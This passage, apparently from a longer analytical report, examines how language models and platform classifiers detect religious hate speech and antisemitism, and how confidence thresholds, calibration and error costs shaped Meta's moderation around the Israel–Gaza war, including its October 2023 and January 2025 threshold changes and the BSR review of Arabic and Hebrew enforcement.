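A trial on campus newspapers was closer to ordinary use. The researchers collected articles from student papers at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia, Michigan and Illinois, and annotators read a recent sample that mentioned Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza. Of 224 articles, 19 described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o, given definitions, found 10 of the 19 (52.6% recall) and wrongly flagged 27 others (27.0% precision). Its false positive rate was about 13% on these real articles, compared with 0% on the invented events about the same communities.

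These figures are rough because there were only 19 incidents. Halevy and colleagues suggest using such a model as a first filter for human reviewers, who would have read 37 articles instead of 224 but missed nearly half of the incidents. A platform that borrowed the method would also have to remember that the model classifies the event an article reports, not the article itself. A correct flag on an article about an attack on Jews means that the attack was antisemitic and is not a reason to remove the article.

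### The same sentence in seven systems

A platform's choice of model affects what counts as hate, even before the platform writes a policy. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built 958,500 hateful sentences from templates such as "All [group] are criminals", using 125 names for groups, and sent them to seven systems. Four were general language models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The others were Perspective and the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. The language models received a short request to rate the text for hate speech, with no definition of the term.

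Averaged over all the systems, sentences about religious groups scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Race scored 0.79, sexual orientation 0.82 and political ideology 0.56. The systems therefore already treated attacks on believers as worse than attacks on political camps, as most platform policies do. But they differed widely over particular groups. These are average scores for hateful sentences about Christians:

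| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.588 |

These figures probably exaggerate the practical disagreement, because the systems do not all flag sentences at the same score. GPT-4o and Claude tended to flag at lower scores than the other language models. Still, one site might protect Christians well and another poorly, without either having written down a reason for the difference. The religious groups named in the test also included Jews, Muslims, Hindus and several Christian denominations, but not Sikhs.

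Before choosing their short request, the researchers tried ten prompts, some of which defined hate speech, on 1,000 potentially harmful sentences. Each language model gave nearly the same answers whatever the prompt, but answers differed substantially between models. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the wording of the request for blunt insults. This may not hold for subtler posts, and the wording made a considerable difference in the test by Patel and colleagues.

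Fasching and Lelkes also tested friendly sentences. Most systems gave them an average score below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's service gave about 0.1. When a slur for Jews replaced the ordinary name, as in "All [slur] are great people", the average score rose to 0.53. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service tended to treat a slur as harmful in any sentence, while other systems gave more weight to the friendly wording. A policy could settle this by saying whether a slur is forbidden even as praise. Users cannot check which rule their platform applies, because Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use, as Fasching points out in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

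### Models with a political role

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as "You are an expert in hate speech detection." Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested how a role's political views affect moderation. They gave models from 2024 and 2025 short descriptions of invented people and had the models answer a political questionnaire in character. They then picked the 400 most politically extreme characters for each model and had the model moderate posts as each of them.

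Giving the models a character to play hardly changed their overall accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B correctly sorted 80.8% of a collection of hateful and harmless posts without a character, and averaged 81.3% with one. But the character did change how readily the models flagged posts. The large Llama 3.1 model flagged 36.7% of the posts when playing left-wing libertarians and 31.5% when playing right-wing authoritarians.

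The clearest differences appeared in 688 Reddit comments, all labelled hateful, that attacked political groups. The table gives the share the large Llama model flagged:

| Target of the comment | Left-wing characters | Right-wing characters |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

When given a political role, the model flagged hate against that role's side more readily. Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern. The smallest Llama model instead flagged more content of every kind in left-wing roles.

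Civelli and colleagues used political targets and deliberately extreme characters, and they give no separate results for religious groups. But posts about Hindutva or Zionism mix politics with religion, and a government or party that supplied the prompt could bias the verdicts on its critics without changing the system's overall accuracy. An auditor would need to compare errors by target and by political side to detect this.

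### Ten questions in place of one verdict

A single verdict makes it hard to see which distinction a model has missed. The method that Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, propose never asks a model whether a post is hate speech. It asks ten narrower questions:

1. Does the text target a protected group or its members?
2. Is it hostile or derogatory towards them?
3. Does it contain a slur?
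4. Does it dehumanise or vilify the group?
5. Does it blame the group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten harm or wish for it?
8. Does it incite or endorse violence?
9. Does the writer endorse the message, as opposed to quoting, reporting, condemning or satirising it?
10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked because of their identity?

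Each question goes to the model in a separate prompt so that one answer cannot influence another. Each prompt includes a short explanation and a few examples. The ten answers then go to a decision tree, a small program that follows yes-or-no branches to a verdict. It learns these branches, which anyone can read, from labelled posts.

For the gurdwara post, a model should answer yes to the first two questions and no to the ninth. For the post in which a passenger repeats the same insult and adds "About time", it should answer yes to all three. If the system removed the gurdwara news report anyway, a moderator could check whether the model had misread the quotation or the tree had failed to use the ninth answer. These faults need different fixes, and an ordinary classifier's score would not show which one had occurred.

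The checklist helps less when a post disguises its target. To answer the first question about the Zionist post, the model still has to work out whether "the Zionists on our street" are Jews. The tenth question raises the dispute over Israel's legitimacy again, since some Jews feel attacked as Jews when someone denies that legitimacy and others do not.

Girón and colleagues tested the method on five public collections in English, with Llama, Gemma and Mistral models from 2024 and 2025. Classifiers trained on a collection generally did better on other posts from the same collection. The checklist lost less accuracy when applied to a collection with different labelling rules, and with some models and training sets it matched or beat the trained classifiers there. This matters to a platform because its users' posts will always differ somewhat from the test data.

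The method still depends on annotators, because the tree learns from their labels. If it were trained on the Persian dataset, in which most of the hateful tweets attack politicians, it could learn to ignore the first question and flag hostile posts regardless of their target. The method also requires ten model requests per post. When a model refuses to answer, the software records whichever of "yes" and "no" the model rated more likely, which hides the refusal.

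### An advocacy group's prompt

The Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against hatred of Jews, wrote its own policy prompt. Its *Testing Next-Generation AI to Better Detect Antisemitism* describes how the group tried the prompt in 2025 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and the Chinese model Kimi K2. Staff labelled about 450 posts using a scheme based on the IHRA definition, and found 37% antisemitic. They chose posts that a reader can judge without the surrounding conversation, many of which require knowledge of old stereotypes or code words.

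Gemini, in its better setting, had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88 for antisemitic posts, and even Kimi K2, the weakest of the three models, had 0.85 and 0.83. The Blue Square Alliance presents these results as a clear gain over earlier work, including the study by Patel and colleagues. Some of the gain is probably real, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The Alliance left out posts that depend on a thread or on recent news, and missing context explains some of the apparent errors in the earlier study.

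Precision and F1 scores also depend on the share of posts that are antisemitic. In its standard setting, Gemini had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the harmless posts. If only 17% of the posts had been antisemitic, as in the Indiana dataset, the same error rates would have lowered its precision to about 0.76 and its F1 score from 0.88 to about 0.81.

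Two instructions in the prompt decide most of the contested cases. The model must separate "policy-based criticism of Israel" from "rhetoric that denies Jewish self-determination", and it must classify a genuinely ambiguous post as not antisemitic.

Under these instructions, "Israel's blockade of Gaza is a crime" should stay up as criticism of a policy. "Israel is an apartheid state" should probably stay up too, since it can be read either way. For the same reason, "No Zionists in our school" should probably stay up, even if it were aimed at the only Jewish family there. "Israel should not exist as a Jewish state" would most likely count as antisemitic. That judgment is stricter than the IHRA text, which makes the verdict depend on context, and much stricter than the Jerusalem Declaration.

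An advocacy group is entitled to draw the line there, and it has stated the line clearly enough for others to dispute. But the same team wrote the prompt and labelled the posts, so its high scores show only that the models can follow the group's line, not that a platform should adopt it. A Palestinian rights group could rewrite the sentence about self-determination, relabel the same posts to match, and quite possibly report scores just as high.

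## Where to set the threshold

Even if a model applies a written policy well, someone still has to decide how high its confidence score must be before the platform acts on a post. Raising this threshold means fewer harmless posts are flagged but more hostile ones are missed. Because hostile posts are rare, the two numbers seldom change by the same amount.

### A million posts at two thresholds

In an invented example, a classifier screens a million posts, of which 20,000 (2%) are hostile and 980,000 are harmless. At a low threshold, the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. At a high threshold, its recall is 60% and its false positive rate is 0.5%.

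| | Low threshold | High threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts flagged | 18,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 49,000 | 4,900 | 44,100 |
| All posts flagged | 67,000 | 16,900 | 50,100 |
| Precision | 27% | 71% | |

At the low threshold, nearly three in four flagged posts are harmless, even though the classifier leaves about 95% of harmless posts unflagged. The high threshold flags 44,100 fewer harmless posts but misses 6,000 more hostile ones, a ratio of about seven to one.

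Only 12% of the 50,100 posts between the two thresholds are hostile. This figure is more useful for choosing between the thresholds than the precision of 27%, which also includes the obvious cases that either threshold would catch.

A prevalence of 2% is also a high estimate. Tonneau and colleagues found 0.29% on Twitter. According to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*, Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism in July 2026 that roughly 0.02% of content is hateful conduct. At that rate, a million posts would contain 200 hostile ones. The high threshold would flag 120 of them along with about 5,000 harmless posts, a precision of 2%. To bring precision back to 71%, the classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless post in 20,000.

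### What each error costs

Whether it is worth missing one more hostile post to avoid flagging seven harmless ones depends on how bad each error is. Let c_FP be the harm from a false positive, c_FN the harm from a false negative, and p the probability that a post is hostile.

- Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP.
- Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × c_FN.

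Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the platform should flag the post when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a threat is four times as bad as hiding a harmless comment, the threshold is 20%. If hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as missing a threat, it is 80%.

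To weigh the two kinds of error, we only need to know how many times worse a miss is than a false flag. In the example, the low threshold is better than the high one if a miss is more than 7.35 times as bad as a false flag (44,100 divided by 6,000). Two people who disagree about the threshold can therefore each state their ratio, and may find that they disagree more about how much harm an insult does than about the software.

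The rule simplifies by treating all misses as equally harmful and all false flags as equally harmful. A threat seen by eight million people does more harm than one seen by eight. The two errors also harm different people, such as a worshipper who is threatened and a critic whose post is wrongly removed, so anyone who sets the ratio between those harms is deciding how much each person counts. A company may also give most weight to its own costs, such as lost advertising.

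### When a score is a probability

The rule works on probabilities, but a classifier's scores may not be probabilities. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual share of hostile posts, so that about 80% of the posts scoring 0.8 are hostile. If the scores are uncalibrated, a platform that sets its threshold at 0.8 does not know what balance of errors it has chosen.

A common cause of poor calibration is a change in prevalence. Researchers often train classifiers on collections in which half the posts are hostile. Scores that are right for such a collection are far too high for a feed in which 2% are. To correct them, one turns the score into odds and multiplies by 2/98, the odds that a post in the feed is hostile. (In the half-hostile collection those odds are 1, so there is nothing to divide by.)

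| Score | Real probability of hostility in the feed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 28% |
| 0.98 | 50% |

A platform that wanted to flag posts more likely hostile than not would need a threshold of 0.98. This correction assumes that hostile and harmless posts each look the same in both places, which is rarely quite true. A safer method is to have people label a random sample of live posts from each band of scores and use the share they find hostile in each band. The platform has to repeat this when the news changes, because an event such as a war brings new words and arguments.

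Scores can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for one kind of post. For example, 60% of all posts that score 0.6 might be hostile, but only 10% of those that name Israel. Calibrating scores separately for posts that name Israel would correct this. Separate calibration would not help where harmless texts score as high as hateful ones, because all the texts would then get much the same probability. Hartmann and colleagues found this overlap in the scores Google's service gave to texts about Jews.

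A language model that answers only "yes" or "no" gives the platform no threshold to adjust. It has one recall and one false positive rate, so the platform must choose between acting on every post marked "yes" and acting on none. If 27% of those posts are hostile, acting on them is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false flag.

A platform can recover a scale in several ways. Some models output the probability they assigned to the word "yes". A platform can also ask several times and count the answers, but in the test by Patel and colleagues, a majority vote over 30 runs barely improved on a single run, which suggests that the runs mostly agreed, even when they were wrong. A third option is to change the wording of the prompt, as the Blue Square Alliance did when it told models to classify ambiguous posts as not antisemitic. An instruction like this works as a higher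 threshold, but the platform has to measure both error rates again to find out how much higher.

### Whose posts make up the average

Suppose 100,000 of the 980,000 harmless posts in the example criticise a government, and the classifier flags 20% of these at the low threshold. These posts then account for 20,000 of the 49,000 false flags, or about two fifths, although they make up only about a tenth of the harmless posts. The false positive rate for the other harmless posts is 3.3%, and the overall rate is still 5%.

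A higher threshold would reduce the number of critics' posts that are falsely flagged, but it might not make their treatment more equal. The 4,900 false flags at the high threshold could consist of 4,000 posts by critics and 900 by everyone else. The critics' false-flag rate would then fall from 20% to 4%, but their share of all false flags would rise from 41% to 82%.

Misses can be just as uneven. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 hostile posts use coded language, like the Zionist post, and the classifier finds 60% of them at the low threshold. To reach an overall recall of 90%, it must find 97.5% of the others. Coded posts then make up 1,600 of the 2,000 hostile posts it misses, so a community whose attackers mostly use coded language gets much less protection than the overall recall suggests.

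### Why counts of hate come out too high

Researchers and governments also use classifiers to measure how much hostility there is. At the low threshold, the classifier flags 67,000 of the million posts, or 6.7%, so counting every flagged post as hate would overstate the amount of hate more than threefold. At the high threshold, it flags 1.69%, which is a slight underestimate.

There is a standard correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests. The flagged share has two parts, the hostile posts that the classifier finds and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

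flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02 for the low threshold and (0.0169 − 0.005) / (0.60 − 0.005) = 0.02 for the high threshold, both equal to the true 2%.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the researcher assumed a false positive rate of 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would drop from 2% to 0.8%. Measuring the rate this precisely takes thousands of labelled harmless posts of the same kind as those in the count.

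Trends in the number of flags are no more reliable. If hostility in the example doubled to 4%, the flags would rise from 67,000 to 84,000, an increase of only 25%. If hostility stayed at 2% but the posts criticising a government doubled from 100,000 to 200,000, the flags would rise to about 83,700. A researcher who saw only the count could not tell whether hostility or political criticism had doubled, and both may well double during a war.

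A German classifier shows how difficult the correction can be in practice. Gatewood, Ring and Smirnova (2021), in *Using a German-language classifier to detect antisemitism on YouTube*, describe a project by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism. They collected 46,215 comments on 1,753 videos and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. A list of 284 keywords and a classifier with 92% accuracy picked out 37,552 comments about Jews, Judaism or Israel.
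2. A list of 83 keywords and a classifier with an accuracy of about 80% reduced these to 745 comments that discussed or expressed antisemitism.
3. A last classifier, also with 80% accuracy, labelled 530 of the 745 as antisemitic.

The researchers added the second step because the software had trouble telling antisemitic comments from comments that accused somebody of antisemitism.

The 530 comments are 1.1% of the collection. But Gatewood and colleagues report accuracy but not recall or the false positive rate, and an accuracy of 80% is compatible with very different totals of antisemitic comments. If the last classifier had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the formula gives about 635 antisemitic comments among the 745. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 40%, its accuracy would still be about 80%, but the formula gives about 422. The earlier steps may also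 have dropped some antisemitic comments.

Even if perfectly corrected, the 1.1% figure would not represent German YouTube as a whole. The researchers deliberately chose videos with a good deal of antisemitism in the comments, because a classifier needs examples to learn from, and YouTube may already have deleted the most obvious cases. The classifier is better suited to another of the project's aims, finding videos that draw many antisemitic comments, which doesn't require detecting every such comment.

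### Meta's lower thresholds after October 7

Meta lowered its thresholds in October 2023 and raised them in January 2025. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and a colleague, reports that Meta normally hid a comment if its system was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. Managers cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories.

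If the scores were calibrated, the cost rule turns each threshold into a judgement about the two errors:

| Threshold | Implied judgement |
|---|---|
| 80% | Hiding a harmless comment is 4 times as bad as missing a hostile one |
| 40% | Missing a hostile comment is 1.5 times as bad as hiding a harmless one |
| 25% | Missing a hostile comment is 3 times as bad as hiding a harmless one |

The weight given to missing a hostile comment, relative to wrongly flagging a harmless one, grew twelvefold between the first and the last. A comment that only just reached the Palestinian threshold was three times as likely to be harmless as hostile.

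The 40% threshold had worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. A Meta spokesperson said that more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold to get similar results there. By the cost rule, a higher rate of violations is not in itself a reason to lower the threshold, because a calibrated score is already higher where hostile comments are more common. It could be a reason if Meta had calibrated the scores in peacetime, because a score of 0.25 would then have stood for a probability above 25% during the war. But for 0.25 to mean what 0.8 had meant before the war, the odds that a comment was hostile would have had to rise twelvefold.

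Meta's tools also had difficulty with the Palestinian Arabic dialect, and in some cases had too little Hebrew data to work well. Low thresholds are especially risky with a classifier that handles a dialect poorly, because it can give harmless sentences middling scores, which a low threshold would flag.

Some of Meta's Muslim employees objected that the company had promised to apply its rules equally everywhere. "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed," one of them wrote. Equal treatment can mean the same threshold for everyone or the same amount of remaining abuse for everyone. One classifier normally can't achieve both when abuse is more common in one place than another. The employees wanted the same threshold, which protects individual speakers. Meta chose to equalize the remaining abuse, which harmed Palestinians who had written nothing hostile.

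The Oversight Board confirmed that Meta had lowered its thresholds but did not give the percentages. According to the Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the change covered the classifiers for hate speech, incitement and bullying, and applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* also lists the classifier for graphic violence. As of 11 December 2023, Meta had not restored the old thresholds.

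The Al-Shifa case concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Its caption blamed the Israeli army. A classifier removed the video for supposedly showing internal organs, and software rejected the user's appeal because the score indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. After the Board took the case, Meta could not establish that the video showed internal organs, and said it should have stayed up even if it did, because the user was raising awareness.

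The Oversight Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the removal, but if the confidence score really was high, the old threshold might also have led to removal. The appeal is the clearer failure, because a second decision based on the same score repeats the first one's mistake at any threshold.

In the hostages case, a user posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life and urged people to understand the horror of the attack. The threshold probably played no part, because Meta had put the video in a matching bank that removed copies automatically. The rule at the time banned such footage even from people who condemned the attack. Meta relaxed the rule around 20 October for a list of prominent accounts, and on 16 November for everyone. The Board accepted the original ban because of the fear that Hamas would broadcast executions, but thought Meta should have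 lifted it sooner.

### Meta's higher thresholds from January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before they took content down. He acknowledged that "it means we're going to catch less bad stuff". In the same statement he said that Meta would stop scanning for less severe violations and wait for users to report them. Meta also loosened its hate speech policy that month, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of the higher threshold.

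Wrongful removals did become rarer. These are Meta's own estimates for all its policies together:

| Period | Share of removals that were mistakes |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% |
| July to September 2025 | under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram |
| Mid-2026 | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram |

The first estimate comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), which also states that mistakes in the United States fell by half within months. The later ones are in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The 2024 estimate leaves out large-scale spam attacks and the others may not, so the improvement is approximate. It was also interrupted in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

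Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is much smaller than one removal in ten because it measures the same mistakes as a share of all content instead of a share of removals. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

The number of removals fell much further than the error rate. The number of hate speech items Meta acted on at Facebook fell 79%, from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. When the royal commission asked Good for a plausible explanation, he said, "I truly don't know".

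If 10% to 20% of the 5.8 million removals and 10% of the 1.2 million were mistakes, Meta made roughly 0.5 to 1.0 million fewer wrongful removals a quarter and 3.6 to 4.1 million fewer correct ones. For each harmless post spared, between three and nine posts that broke the old rules stayed up. In the million invented posts, by contrast, a higher threshold spared seven harmless posts for each extra miss. Meta's change was worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is at least three times as bad as a miss.

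The estimate could be very inaccurate. Meta has not published a separate error rate for hateful conduct, which is harder to judge than nudity or spam. The people insulted in some of the posts that stayed up might count them as misses, but Meta would not, because those posts no longer broke its rules after the January rewrite.

Evidence on how much abuse users see is mixed. Meta found that the prevalence of violating content stayed level in most categories in early 2025. On Facebook, bullying rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that these figures probably don't reflect what is happening, because the changes also affected what Meta counts as a violation.

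The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, from the six months before the change and the six months after. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments tripled. The number of comments had grown as well, however, from 2.2 to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. As shares of all comments, the increases are much smaller:

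| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All abuse | 24,000 (1.1%) | 78,000 (1.4%) |
| Threats of violence | 1,800 (0.08%) | 7,600 (0.14%) |
| Hate | 6,900 (0.31%) | 30,000 (0.54%) |
| Bullying | 15,700 (0.71%) | 39,900 (0.71%) |

The percentages are a better guide to moderation than the counts, because Meta had also begun to recommend more political content. They suggest that threats and hate became more common but bullying did not. A politician who received four times as many threats is still worse off, whatever the percentage. The figures come from language models that were about 79% accurate, so false positives could substantially affect these small percentages. The hate category combines religion with race, sex and sexuality, and Meta disputes the conclusions.

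### The case for each direction

In an emergency, a platform has good reasons to lower a threshold. Comments arrive faster than reviewers can read them, and people may act on a call to violence within hours. Hiding a comment is also a milder step than deleting a post or suspending an account. But the rule depends only on the ratio between the harm of missing a hateful post and the harm of removing a legitimate one, and a war can raise both. Journalists had little access to Gaza in November 2023, so wrongly removing a video from a hospital could mean losing news or evidence of a crime. The Oversight Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it did not accept a bias towards removing graphic posts that condemn or document possible war crimes.

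The case for a lower threshold was therefore stronger for threats and incitement than for graphic footage, and stronger in the first days than two months later. Meta reduced the harm of its mistakes by not issuing strikes for copies that its matching banks removed. It would have reduced that harm further by setting an end date for the lower thresholds and checking samples of the hidden Palestinian comments to see how many were harmless.

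The main argument for high thresholds is that the old filters also removed posts by the people they were meant to protect. Good told the commission that Jewish communities had reported losing posts against antisemitism after 7 October. Waiting for user reports should also make the software more precise. If 20% of reported posts are hostile instead of 2%, the low threshold in the example has a precision of 82% instead of 27%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the harmless posts that people report tend to be contentious and hard to judge.

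This only works if people report hostile posts and the platform then acts. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* describes a study which found that platforms had removed about 19% of the antisemitic posts users had flagged and 18% of those they had not. On those figures, reporting made almost no difference. The Anti-Defamation League found that Instagram left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content its researchers reported. Information Age reports that during the commission's hearings, Meta at first found no violation in at least four antisemitic Facebook posts, then removed them when someone asked for a review. Reports also come only after somebody has seen the post. Good himself called removing violating content before anyone views it "the gold standard", according to Shepparton News.

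### Separate thresholds for removal, reach and review

A platform can use two thresholds. Of the million posts, software could remove those above the high threshold and send the 50,100 between the two thresholds to human reviewers. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the platform would catch 90% of the hostile posts and wrongly remove 4,900 harmless ones. Reviewing would take about 418 hours at thirty seconds a post. Reviewers do make mistakes, as in the Taliban news case, so the real result would be somewhat worse.

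The cost rule extends to several actions. Here are invented costs for each:

| Action | If the post is harmless | If the post is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 0 | 3 |
| Reduce its reach | 2 | 0.75 |
| Remove it | 6 | 0 |
| Send it to a person | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The action with the lowest expected loss depends on the probability that a post is hostile. With these numbers, the platform should leave a post up if the probability is below 17%, remove it above 92%, and send it to a human reviewer in between. If reviewers are so overloaded that each review adds a loss of 1.5, the platform should not send them any posts. It should instead leave posts up below 47%, reduce their reach between 47% and 84%, and remove them above 84%. In a crisis with too few reviewers, software should therefore remove somewhat more posts, but most of the doubtful ones should stay online with reduced reach.

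Meta already uses something like a bottom threshold. It takes posts out of the review queue when its language models classify them as non-violating with high confidence, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest. Meta also varies its enforcement by audience. For example, it still hides bullying posts from teenage users without waiting for a report.

Reducing reach makes the most sense for hostile posts that do their harm through recommendations. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a test in which the Nexus Project opened new Instagram accounts and watched antisemitic videos on them. In less than an hour, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic. The testers had sought out such videos, so an ordinary user might see far fewer. Still, a platform could stop recommending them at a much lower threshold than it would need to delete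 them.

For someone who posts in order to reach strangers, though, losing recommendations can be nearly as bad as removal. When Meta restored the hospital and hostage videos, it put them behind a warning screen and kept them out of recommendations. The Oversight Board approved of the screen but called the loss of reach disproportionate, since only adults could see the videos and the public had a strong interest in them. In the table, wrongly reducing a post's reach counts as a third as bad as wrongly removing it. If it counted as three quarters as bad, reducing reach would not have the lowest expected harm at any probability. Users may also never notice that a post has lost its audience, and then they have no reason to appeal.

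## What enforcement by platforms and governments has shown

Researchers who test a classifier choose the texts it classifies. Evidence about mistakes on live platforms comes instead from outside reviewers who see a company's internal data, groups that collect users' complaints, and individual appeals. All three have documented serious mistakes, but none has produced an error rate for posts about religion.

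An internal review could produce an error rate if people who know the language judged a random sample of removed posts and another of posts left up. Collected complaints can establish a minimum number of mistakes of a given kind, but not how common they are, because people don't report correct decisions. An appealed case proves only one mistake, though it is often the best source on which rule a moderator applied and what the software did. The Oversight Board picks difficult or important cases, so the share it overturns doesn't show how often Meta gets ordinary posts wrong.

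### An inside review of Arabic and Hebrew

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. After the case of the shared Al Jazeera report, the Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, a sustainable business consultancy. BSR examined internal data and individual removals, interviewed staff and affected users, and published its findings in September 2022.

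BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that its software flagged Arabic posts at a much higher rate before anyone reported them. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting. However, Meta also missed Arabic posts inciting violence against Israelis and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

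The phrase "per user" matters, as these invented figures show:

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Posts removed by mistake | 200 | 20 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 users | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share of removals that were mistakes | 20% | 20% |

Here Arabic speakers have ten times as many wrongful removals, although a removal is equally likely to be wrong in either language. The gap could come from a classifier that scans only one language, from a real difference in how many posts break the rules, or from both. BSR had no data on how common violations were in each language, and it warned that there was no "ground truth" for how much Meta should have removed. It also published no figures, because Meta's data were not reliable enough for formal disclosure. The review is therefore good evidence that treatment was unequal and of the likely causes,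 but not of how large the difference was.

BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, because it is less common than others and the moderators who labelled the training data did not always understand it. If a moderator from Morocco misreads a Palestinian idiom as a threat, the classifier learns the mistake and repeats it on posts no moderator has seen. Hebrew moderators had an easier task, since the language is more standardised and most of them knew the local context.

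In one of the worst mistakes, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results while people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had just entered during prayers. A contractor's employee had put the hashtag on a blocklist while adding terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group.

Meta's policy on dangerous organisations had an unequal effect even when moderators applied it correctly. It draws on American terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on people and groups that have identified as Muslim. Hamas was listed and also governed Gaza, and the policy made no exception for praising a listed group's work in government. A Gazan who thanked the local authorities for mending a water main could have violated the policy. Violations carried heavy penalties, and users who did not appeal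 kept any strikes they had received by mistake.

BSR found no evidence that Meta or its staff intended to harm any group. It called the bias unintentional, meaning that policies and processes that seemed neutral affected some people more than others.

Hostility to Jews that Meta had missed was harder to assess. Monitoring groups had recorded clearly antisemitic posts that Meta failed to remove, and BSR thought moderators lacked the cultural knowledge to recognise them and did not know some of the smaller European languages. But Meta did not label hate speech by target, so it could not tell whether antisemitism had increased on its platforms that month.

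### What Meta did about it

In its final progress report, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented by the middle of that year, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. The count of 16 is generous because Meta's "complete" category includes partial implementation, and the company had promised to carry out three of the 16 only in part, including those on language staffing and on urgent reports from outside groups.

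Some of the changes address the causes BSR identified. Meta (2024) replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower one on "glorification", allowed more political discussion, and stopped giving strikes for unclear references to listed attacks and ideologies. In November 2024 it introduced a system that recognises Arabic dialects and sends posts to moderators likely to understand them. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rate from before or after the change.

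Meta dropped the recommendations that would have made such a comparison easier for outsiders. It will not follow the Oversight Board's recommendation to count hostile posts by the group they attack, and it has stopped work on telling users more precisely why a post led to a strike.

### A thousand complaints

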